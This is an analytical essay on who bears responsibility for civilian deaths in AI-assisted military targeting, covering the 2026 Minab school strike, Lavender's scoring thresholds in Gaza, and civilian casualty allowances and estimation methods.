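In the US system, every possible target has a basic encyclopedia (BE) number, and one organisation is responsible for keeping the information under that number up to date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains the database, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

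Some parts of a target record can be wrong while others are right. Suppose a record lists a naval depot at a set of coordinates, and the depot has since become a school. The coordinates are still correct, but the identification is false and there is no longer a reason to attack. A more accurate missile makes this kind of mistake worse, because it is more likely to hit the school.

Vetting, the check on the intelligence behind a target, is supposed to catch such errors. It is optional under current US doctrine, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign.

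Once a building is on the list, the next person has to find a reason to spare it, and find it in time, rather than a reason to attack it. The listing has this effect even though it does not authorise anyone to attack the building.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school was on the same block as a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the base.

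Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence divided them. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer, lists other changes visible from above: the watchtowers near the building were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Post's analysis dates the dividing wall to 2015 and identifies a play area in Google Earth imagery from 2017.

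In 2019, according to The Decoder's summary, an American analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag the changes, but the tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its record in that database.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Times report in the Oman Observer notes that Iran's navy had also been a lower priority for the DIA than Iran's missiles or China. Its records therefore probably got less attention.

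Reporters' sources disagree about what the entry for the school contained. One told the Post that the entry identified the building as a factory and that the building was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the missiles had missed it or officials had mistaken the school for it. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the Times that the DIA's "target coding" labelled the school building as military when the agency passed it to Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war. Officers there then created the coordinates. If the Times's sources are right, the missiles hit the building the officers meant to hit.

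In the weeks before the war, staff added hundreds of locations to the target set. The Post's sources did not know whether the school was one of them. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting process.

According to a July CNN report, relayed by the progressive news site Common Dreams, three sources said senior commanders had received messages warning that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said the commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the software used to develop targets. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese account of the same CNN report, explains that analysts were short of time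 and first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed most dangerous to US forces. They left many lower-priority records unchanged, including the school's. An image from December 2025 appears to show people playing in the schoolyard.

When the bombing began on 28 February, the school announced it was closing and teachers telephoned parents to collect their children. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a teacher and a waiting father put it closer to 11:20. At least two missiles hit the school and a neighbouring pharmacy, and some witnesses counted three or more explosions. The school building, which had the boys' classrooms on the ground floor and the girls' above them, collapsed.

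The reported death toll rose quickly. Minab's governor announced 51 dead students within hours, Iran's education ministry gave 149 the next day, and by mid-March Iranian officials reported at least 175 dead. State media later gave 168 children and 14 adults. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered an earlier total of 168 to 156, including 120 students, 26 teachers and a fetus. Airwars (2026) probably made the most careful independent count, checking names against many sources and reconstructing family trees. Its October update records at least 157 dead, all identified by name. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13.

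An official told Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, but President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May Admiral Cooper, Centcom's commander, testified that the inquiry was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. If so, the base may well have belonged on the target list, but that would not explain why the entry covered a building full of children behind its own wall. Human rights lawyers also dispute whether the military took the precautions the law requires.

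An officer from outside Centcom submitted findings in April. In July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Centcom had restricted access to the interviews and that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the failures went back years. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon would not release its findings until after the November elections at the earliest.

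### Was it the analysts or the software?

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued on 18 March that the people who compile target lists were at fault for the strike, which many people had blamed on AI in the first weeks. The US military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, but the base in Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. Analysts had missed the new walls in the imagery. They had also either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database, although a search of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school.

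Albergotti's sources were former military officials and people who knew parts of the bombing campaign. They could describe how the United States normally builds its lists, and they were describing that usual practice when they said reviewers "would have" looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They were speaking less than three weeks after the strike, when the formal inquiry had barely begun, and had little way of knowing whether anyone had done so. The later report of the 2019 note also changes the account, since at least one analyst had noticed the walls.

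Bloomberg's account, published six months later and summarised in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), gave AI a larger role. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. They were better placed to know what happened because the investigators had interviewed people involved in the strike. But outsiders cannot check their descriptions against the findings, and officials may find it easier to blame software than a colleague.

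"Reliance on AI" could also mean several things. Maven might have proposed the school as a target. It might have taken an existing record, ranked it and supplied it to planners along with a thousand others. Or officers might have assumed that anything on Maven's screen had already been checked. The mistake would have begun with the software only in the first case.

There is little public evidence for that first case. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and a former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Most likely, people left a record uncorrected for years and software helped other people act on it quickly. That would fit both Albergotti's account and Bloomberg's. If so, the same error could have killed the same children without any AI, though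 in a slower war someone might have had time to find it.

Staffing made a late discovery less likely. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Michigan Public (2026), carrying an NPR report, said the Pentagon had cut the teams that work on preventing civilian harm by 90 percent. Those teams help with no-strike lists and checking targets. Former officials interviewed by O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, thought people may be unable to keep up with the pace the software allows.

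### What Central Command has changed

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use. Centcom also uses more public information and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

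An automatic comparison with an online map might well have identified the school, but another warning protects people only if someone has to resolve it before the strike. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting software already displayed warnings in February and commanders went ahead anyway.

Maven still cannot correct the official database. An analyst who sees a flag and drops a target from today's plan must also get the record changed, or the next planner will start from the same false entry. Something similar happened to the 2019 note.

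### Who decided that these people would die?

The list entry does well on the contrast test because it explains why missiles hit this school and not another one in Minab. But many entries were out of date that morning, and most of their buildings had presumably not become schools. Unlike the harmless outdated entries, this one listed a building that had become a school, and nobody had corrected the record. Analysts had corrected other entries, but they updated launchers first, for understandable reasons, and did not get to this one.

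The school's entry on the target list did not determine which pupils would die. Mahdieh Rasouli, a teacher at the school, was killed in the attack, but her son and nephew survived because of its timing. She had sent them to their grandfather's house, and they had barely arrived when the missiles struck.

Several people probably had enough control to prevent the deaths. The organisation responsible for the record could have corrected it, a reviewer could have compared two satellite images, and a commander could have held back every target with an outdated file. The last option would have taken a lot of work, but perhaps less than it seems. If comparing old and new images takes half an hour per target, rechecking the 1,000 targets struck on the first day would take 500 hours, or one working day for about 63 analysts. The Israeli military has said the two countries spent thousands of hours identifying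 sites. However, the full list was longer than 1,000, and the same analysts were busy looking for launchers.

People further along the chain had less control than their position suggests, because they relied on the same record. For instance, an estimate of civilian deaths starts from what the building is and who uses it. Staff who believed the building was naval had no reason to include schoolchildren in their estimate. A wrong identification can therefore also cause the later check meant to limit harm to civilians to fail.

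Public accounts suggest that the analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed, but not that the United States would attack it seven years later. No one has shown that the people who approved the strike knew about the school. Nobody is known to have had both pieces of information at once, and there was no link to bring them together.

The commanders may still have known that they were likely to hit some civilian building, even if they did not know which building was a school. A warning that hundreds of records are old makes it likely that some of them are wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 of the records behind a day's strikes are out of date, and that 1 in 200 of those buildings has passed into civilian use. On average, 2.5 strikes would hit civilian buildings. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. The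 real error rate is unknown.

No public evidence suggests that any American involved intended to kill schoolchildren. Those who approved the strike presumably intended to destroy a military building. The children were inside the building that, according to the Times, the officers had chosen to hit, so they were not bystanders in the usual sense. Whether the commanders showed disregard for civilian lives depends on what the warnings looked like. Ignoring an alert about this one site would have been very hard to excuse, but a standard notice attached to most Iranian records is easier to overlook. CNN's account, as others relay it, sounds more like a standard notice. Even so, if commanders read the notice and went ahead to save time, they chose to let other people bear the risk.

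Authority was spread out too. The former defence official told the Post that a three-star commander usually approves a target, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. Either the DIA or Centcom's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for the record, but a source who knew the process well could not say which. The public still does not know who approved the school as a target.

### Can anyone decide by leaving a record alone?

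It seems odd to say that someone decided these deaths by not correcting a database. A decision normally requires considering a question, and a clerk who never opens the file has not considered it. The clerk may be negligent, but negligence is a different fault from deciding to kill.

In Minab, though, the failures to act were of different kinds. The 2019 analyst considered the question, wrote the answer down and left nothing out, unlike the police officer in Davidovic's story of the prosecutor, who knew about a video that supported the suspect's alibi and omitted it. If the analyst had no way to change the official record, it would be unfair to call the missing correction the analyst's choice. Those who reviewed the building later and changed nothing may have overlooked the walls, which would be a mistake of observation, or they may have seen them and assumed that the correction was somebody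 else's job, which would be much closer to a choice.

The people who put launchers ahead of fixed sites decided which errors to leave in place without knowing what the errors were. If commanders then read the warnings and used the old records anyway, they decided to accept whatever mistakes remained. Neither group chose these particular children, but this was more than an oversight, because both chose a policy under which some people in wrongly listed buildings would probably die.

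Responsibility is easily lost when each person assumes someone else has checked. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA wrongly identified it as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance was basic to intelligence work but had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". In 2026 officials gave much the same explanation for Minab.

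The effect of an omission also depends on a rule that somebody made or kept. In the American database, an old entry apparently stays usable until a person changes it. If entries expired after, say, three years without review, the same neglect would have taken the school off the list. The people who maintain the system therefore decide what happens when everyone else does nothing, and they can decide this long before a war, with time to think. But an expiry rule would also drop real missile depots from the list, and analysts short of time might renew hundreds of entries without checking them.

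## Is setting a classifier's threshold a decision to kill?

The school in Minab was on the target list because of an out-of-date record about a single building. Software that classifies people can add thousands of names to a list in one run. Somebody has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the software adds their name, and that may be a data scientist who never opens a target file.

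### Scores and thresholds

A classifier gives each person or object a score and flags any whose score reaches a chosen number, the threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes the threshold as a setting that people can adjust to trade one kind of error for another. A lower threshold flags more fighters but also more people who are not fighters, and a higher one does the reverse.

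Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. At a strict setting, the software finds 80 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of everyone else. At a loose setting, it finds 90 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent.

| | Strict | Loose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 24,000 | 27,000 | +3,000 |
| Fighters missed | 6,000 | 3,000 | −3,000 |
| Non-fighters flagged | 1,940 | 9,700 | +7,760 |
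| Share of flags that are wrong | 7.5% | 26.4% | |

Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate, applied to 970,000 people, wrongly flags about 9,700 of them. The looser setting adds about 2.6 non-fighters for every extra fighter, so 72 percent of the new names are wrong. An officer who knows only that 26 percent of the whole list is wrong would badly underestimate the errors among the new names.

The results also depend on the base rate, the share of people who are fighters. If the territory had only 3,000 fighters, the strict setting would flag 2,400 of them and 1,994 other people, and 45 percent of the flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags can therefore rise during a war, even if no one changes the classifier, because many of the fighters have died or fled.

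A civilian example shows how much a threshold can matter. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) covers software that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel beneath the surface of the sea. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.80, without retraining the software, cut false positives from 26,472 to 6,193 but also lowered the share of real waves found from 96 to 82 percent. Even at the higher threshold, more than half of the flags that people checked were wrong.

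### The exchange rate between errors

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out where the threshold should be if one error is worse than the other. Let p be the probability that a person is a fighter. Flagging that person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost(FP), where FP is a false positive. Leaving the person alone has an expected cost of p × cost(FN), where FN is a false negative, or a missed fighter. Flagging is the better choice when

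p > cost(FP) / (cost(FP) + cost(FN))

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If wrongly flagging someone is nine times as bad as missing a fighter, the threshold is 90 percent. If missing a fighter is four times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, the threshold is 20 percent, and the army should flag many people who are probably not fighters. Elkan notes that acting on the less likely possibility can be rational, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

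The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer values from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives a medical example. If a man would have a biopsy at a 20 percent risk of prostate cancer but not at a lower one, he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

By the same reasoning, loosening the setting in the invented territory makes sense only if missing a fighter is at least 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. If the army kills everyone on the list and all lives count equally, each extra fighter's death must save at least 2.6 lives on average. Killing the commander of a rocket unit might save that many, but killing a junior member whom nobody bothered to track before the war probably would not.

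This simple version of the rule leaves out the harm a correct flag can do, such as when the strike also kills the fighter's family. The fuller version in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) can include that harm. Suppose that missing a fighter is as bad as four wrongful deaths, and that each strike kills one bystander as well as its target. The threshold then rises from 20 to 40 percent. With four bystanders per strike it reaches 100 percent, and with more than four, even certainty that the target is a fighter would not be enough.

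Someone who sets a threshold has not necessarily accepted the exchange rate it implies, because they may not know the error rates. The score also may not be a true probability, so a rating of 80 out of 100 need not mean an 80 percent chance. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme.

A quota may also determine the threshold. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions made case by case from those in which a fixed number of cases must be chosen. If headquarters wants 30,000 names, the threshold is the 30,000th-highest score, and nobody needs to weigh false positives against false negatives. The officer who set the quota has still fixed an exchange rate between the two errors, perhaps without knowing it.

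### What sources said about Lavender

The main account of Lavender is Abraham's, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, looked for those characteristics in the rest of the population, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100.

Four of the officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer called B., said this was the peak and that the number kept changing, because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". On days when they ran short of targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

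B. was describing two separate settings, the threshold for how closely a person must resemble a Hamas operative and the definition of who counts as one. B. said the definition was sometimes broader, and the software then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers. He worried that this would teach the software to pick out people who communicate like civilians.

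The length of the list is a reason to doubt that its error rate was only 10 percent. Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). If 90 percent of the 37,000 people on the list were correctly identified, it would have included 33,300 militants, more than the highest estimate. But the list also covered Islamic Jihad, and the estimates may have been too low, so the comparison doesn't prove that the error rate was above 10 percent.

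The IDF denies using AI to predict who is a militant. In its full reply, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it added that Lavender "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

Abraham also obtained evidence against the denial that doesn't depend on unnamed sources: footage of a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", who led the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, and said: "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the decisions in the end. The lecture is good evidence that the military had built software to score people. But he was describing a system first used in May 2021, so the lecture doesn't show how officers used Lavender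 after October 2023.

### What "90 percent accurate" could mean

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found the system 90 percent accurate. The army then approved its sweeping use. "90 percent accurate" could mean at least three things.

It could be the share of all the software's classifications that are right, which is the usual technical meaning of accuracy. Flores and colleagues criticise this measure for treating all errors as equally serious. It is also easy to score well on, since software that flagged nobody in the invented territory would be 97 percent accurate. The loose setting wrongly flags 7,760 more people than the strict one, yet its accuracy is only half a point lower, at 98.7 percent against 99.2.

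It could also be the share of real fighters that the software finds. For example, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *What is the kill chain* that its Avengers system identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment in video feeds. That figure does not measure how often the system mistakes a tractor for a tank.

Or it could be the share of flagged people who really are fighters. This is the most likely meaning for Lavender, because the staff reportedly drew their sample from people the software had already selected. If so, about 3,700 of the 37,000 did not belong on the list.

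The true number could have been higher. A check of 300 people would give a margin of error of only three or four percentage points either way. The bigger problem is that officers reportedly kept changing the settings after the check. In the invented territory, a check at the strict setting would find that 7.5 percent of flags were wrong. If the army then switched to the loose setting, staff could go on quoting 7.5 percent while the real figure was 26 percent.

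The answer also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham's sources said they tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as its own armed wing. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says Lavender misidentified about 10 percent of targets "even by its own lax criteria". Lax criteria can lower the measured error rate without changing who is on the list. Suppose 3,000 of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged at the loose setting are police officers. If the army counts police as fighters, the error rate drops from 26 to 18 percent.

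### How many people, and which ones

Moving the threshold changes the outcome only for people who score between the old setting and the new one. If an officer lowers it from 80 to 70, a man who scores 85 is on the list either way and a man who scores 60 is off it either way, but a man who scores 75 is added because of the officer's choice. In the invented territory, 10,760 people score between 70 and 80.

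The officer can know that roughly 7,760 of them are not fighters without being able to name one. Which people they are depends mostly on the data and on the characteristics somebody told the software to look for. Abraham's sources said Lavender wrongly flagged relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a militant's old phone. So even if the people who chose phone records as evidence had no say over the threshold, they put anyone with a second-hand phone at greater risk.

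Some of the deaths were a matter of chance. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else. Even if the software was right about the phone's original owner, the strike would kill the wrong man. Raising the threshold would not reliably prevent this, because the owner may have had a very high score.

### Are the victims only statistical?

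People often distinguish between identified victims, whom we can name in advance, and statistical victims, whom we can only count. A government that raises a speed limit can predict extra deaths, but few would say it has decided to kill those drivers. Someone who sets a threshold might defend the choice in the same way. Loosening the setting in the example raises each non-fighter's risk of being wrongly flagged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100, and the person who loosens it has nothing against any of them.

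The comparison with roads is weak in two ways. Drivers accept some risk in return for getting home sooner, and the man considering a biopsy bears the harm of either mistake himself, but a civil defence worker in Gaza gets no such benefit from a looser threshold. The risk also falls mostly on people whose phones, relatives or jobs resemble those of militants.

Another difference matters more, I think the usual view of statistical victims misses it: the software produces names.

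Once the software has run, every person it wrongly flagged is on a list of 36,700 names. The army doesn't know which names are wrong, but it can find out about any of them by checking, so these victims are statistical only until someone looks into their cases. A road planner, by contrast, can't look up who will crash next year.

One of Abraham's sources described a policy of going ahead without checking whether the software was right about a given person. "Mistakes were treated statistically", he said. Another source defended this for junior suspects, saying there was no time in war to build a case against each one.

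That defence has some merit. Any army that fights an enemy without uniforms will kill some people by mistake, however careful it is. If foreseeing such deaths were enough to make a choice a decision to kill innocent people, every order to fight such an enemy would be one. But the defence is weakened because the person who loosened the threshold had a stricter setting available, and moving away from it added more non-fighters than fighters.

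A man who is wrongly flagged differs from a bystander because the crew that bombs his house is trying to kill him, in the mistaken belief that he is a fighter. Whoever set the threshold did not want that mistake, but knew that the army would make it thousands of times if it acted on the whole list.

### Human analysts also make mistakes

B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger can distort an analyst's judgment, and nobody publishes an analyst's false-alarm rate. If software makes fewer mistakes on the same cases, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

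In US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Tech Brew. These figures predate the Iran war, and the software may have improved a good deal since. Identifying objects such as trucks is also a different problem from deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an older case in which the real rate was closer to 25 percent, which is a reason to be wary of headline figures.

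Software with a lower error rate than human analysts can still cause more wrongful deaths because it names many more people. Analysts who are wrong 20 percent of the time and name 100 people make 20 mistakes. Software that is wrong 10 percent of the time and names 37,000 makes 3,700. Comparing only the error rates is fair only if the army would have attacked the same number of people without the software. But Abraham's sources said the army turned to automation because it had decided to target tens of thousands of junior members and could not investigate them all by hand.

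### A flag is not yet a strike

The best defence of the person who sets the threshold is that other people act afterwards. If analysts use a flag only to decide whom to investigate, a loose threshold can be sensible, just as a doctor may order a cheap test for many healthy patients. The IDF's stated rules describe this kind of use.

How well the defence works depends on how many mistakes the analysts catch. At the loose setting, they would have to remove 80 percent of the wrongly flagged people to get back to the 1,940 on the strict list, while reading 41 percent more files. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warns that militaries chain algorithms together, so the flaws of one feed into the next, and that automation bias leads reviewers to accept the errors.

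Abraham's sources said the only identity check for junior suspects was whether the target was a man. If so, the check could remove women flagged by mistake but not civilian men. The sources also said they were essentially asked to treat Lavender's output as an order. The IDF denies that its procedures work this way.

Setting a threshold is therefore closer to a decision to kill when the people who review the flagged names are less able or willing to reject them. Whoever sets the threshold can partly judge this by asking how many of last week's flags the analysts rejected, and why. If they rejected almost none from a list on which thousands of names are probably wrong, lowering the threshold will get more people killed who are not fighters, and the person lowering it has good reason to know that.

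## Who decides how many bystanders may be killed?

A senior commander or politician sets the civilian casualty allowance in advance. This is the maximum number of expected civilian deaths at which officers at a given level of command may go ahead with a strike. A woman who lives upstairs from a suspected fighter may live or die depending partly on that number. To apply it, staff need an estimate of how many people the strike would harm.

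### How staff make the estimate

The most detailed public account of the method is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced by a classified edition. It has five levels of analysis. In the first four, analysts draw a zone around the target, sized to the weapon, and look for civilians or civilian buildings inside it. If they find any, they can try another weapon, move the aimpoint or set the bomb to explode underground, and then draw a smaller zone. At the first three levels, a person standing in the open just outside the zone may still have almost a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.

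If civilians remain inside the zone, analysts go to the fifth level and work out a figure for each building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The population figure comes from a table for the region, which has separate entries for homes, schools, hospitals, shops and other places, each with figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is 1 for a building near the explosion and 0.25 for one that only the outer half of the zone reaches. The total includes the injured as well as the dead.

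Suppose a bomb would affect 6,000 square feet of an apartment block close to the target, and the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and five at night. The estimate is 12 casualties by day and 30 at night. If the allowance is 15, the analyst adds the restriction "Day attack only". If it is 30, the crew may strike at any hour. The allowance can therefore affect when the bomb falls and which neighbours are at home at the time.

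The method leaves out passers-by, faulty weapons and secondary explosions. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives planted by the Islamic State, and more than 100 civilians died. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were in the building, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction, notes that most incidents of collateral damage came from misidentified targets. The formula cannot detect a misidentified target, as the school in Minab shows.

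### The American cutoff value

The United States called its allowance for civilian deaths in a strike the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, or NCV. A strike estimated to exceed it needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated that power.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traced the idea of a preset limit on civilian deaths to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A Predator drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because the four people around him might have been civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. He told Defense Daily that Central Command held a conference some months later to set the numbers, so that a commander with a limit, or NCV, of six could tell the lawyers that a strike expected to kill four civilians was allowed.

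For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was about 30 civilian deaths. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up* quotes Marc Garlasco, then a Pentagon intelligence analyst, who said planners could accept up to 29 civilian deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein. At 30, they had to ask President Bush or Defense Secretary Rumsfeld. According to a book by Andrew Cockburn cited in the article, officials almost always gave permission.

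The number later fell to zero for most targets, although Gersten recalled that it was 30 for Osama bin Laden. Commanders fighting the Islamic State were then allowed to risk more civilian casualties. Defense Daily dates this change to the end of 2016, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) had already reported it that April. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former official said the number determined which commander had to approve a strike. There was no clear-cut way to choose the number, and staff often relied on their own judgment.

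Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk killing 15 civilians. Gersten said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". That suggests the cutoff stopped few strikes, although Gersten may not have called about the ones he expected Austin to refuse. In 2018 the Pentagon dropped the cutoff values from its doctrine, saying it had found them neither effective nor useful.

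### The orders in Gaza

Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the Israeli army allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians for every junior militant Lavender marked. In earlier conflicts, the army had not allowed any civilian deaths for low-ranking militants, according to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, which summarises the same investigation.

Eight months later, New York Times reporters found orders that broadly matched this account. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Israeli military has four levels of risk, which allow zero, up to five, up to ten and up to 20 civilian deaths. Before the war, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the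 limit rarely reached ten. On 7 October the highest level became the standard.

| Date | What the order allowed |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even for the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| Two days later | No daily limit |
| 5 November | More than ten civilians needs special permission if the target is a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat |
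| Late January 2024 | More than ten needs special permission for almost every target except the most senior commanders |

Senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, could approve strikes that endangered more than 20 civilians. Four officers told the Times that on a few occasions senior commanders approved strikes that each endangered more than 100. Three said that one of these strikes killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in late October. A monitoring group estimates that it killed at least 125 other people.

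The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It pointed to the scale of the Hamas attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. A senior officer said the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat. In its earlier statement, quoted by Fortune, the military said it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive collateral damage.

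It is hard to say how many deaths the higher allowance caused, because the leadership changed other rules on the same day. Israel targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, twice. In 2014 Israeli officers telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 a one-ton bomb hit without warning and killed him and 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby. Either a lower allowance or a telephone warning might have saved the relatives.

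The daily limit could have mattered more than the limit per strike. If every strike had risked the full 20 civilians, the army would have reached the daily limit of 500 after 25 strikes. At the average of 429 targets a day in the first five weeks, it could have risked only slightly more than one civilian per target. Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, warned that officers might read the figure of 500 as a quota. That was a real danger, but removing the limit left no ceiling on the daily total.

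### A low estimate works like a high allowance

If staff estimate only half the true number of bystanders, the effect is the same as doubling the limit on how many may be killed. With a limit of 20, strikes that endanger 40 will pass.

In Gaza, officers often lacked time to watch a building. Kingsley describes a model that divided the territory into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one. Officers assumed that people had left a building at the same rate as its sector. The model handled power cuts badly and did not account for families crowding together for safety.

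On 16 November 2023 a strike aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house in a largely empty neighbourhood of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If three-quarters of the neighbours had left, the model would have estimated that four people were in the house, which is within even a limit of five. Two surviving brothers said 52 people were inside. At least 42 died. The officers' actual estimate is not public. If it was close to four, lowering the limit from 20 to five would not have saved the family, and the choice of model affected these deaths more than the choice of limit did.

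American officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drones. But the military rarely counted the civilians it had killed, so officers could hardly tell how far off the estimates were. The United States has had a similar problem. Garlasco told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years he had not seen the Pentagon compare its predictions with actual deaths. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how well one tool reduces casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and said such figures were necessary.

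### A trigger or a permission

Two armies can have the same allowance of 20 expected bystander deaths and use it differently. In the first, a more senior officer must decide on any strike with an estimate above 20, and an officer with a lower estimate must still judge whether the target is worth the expected deaths. In the second, an officer may approve any strike with an estimate below 20 without making that judgment.

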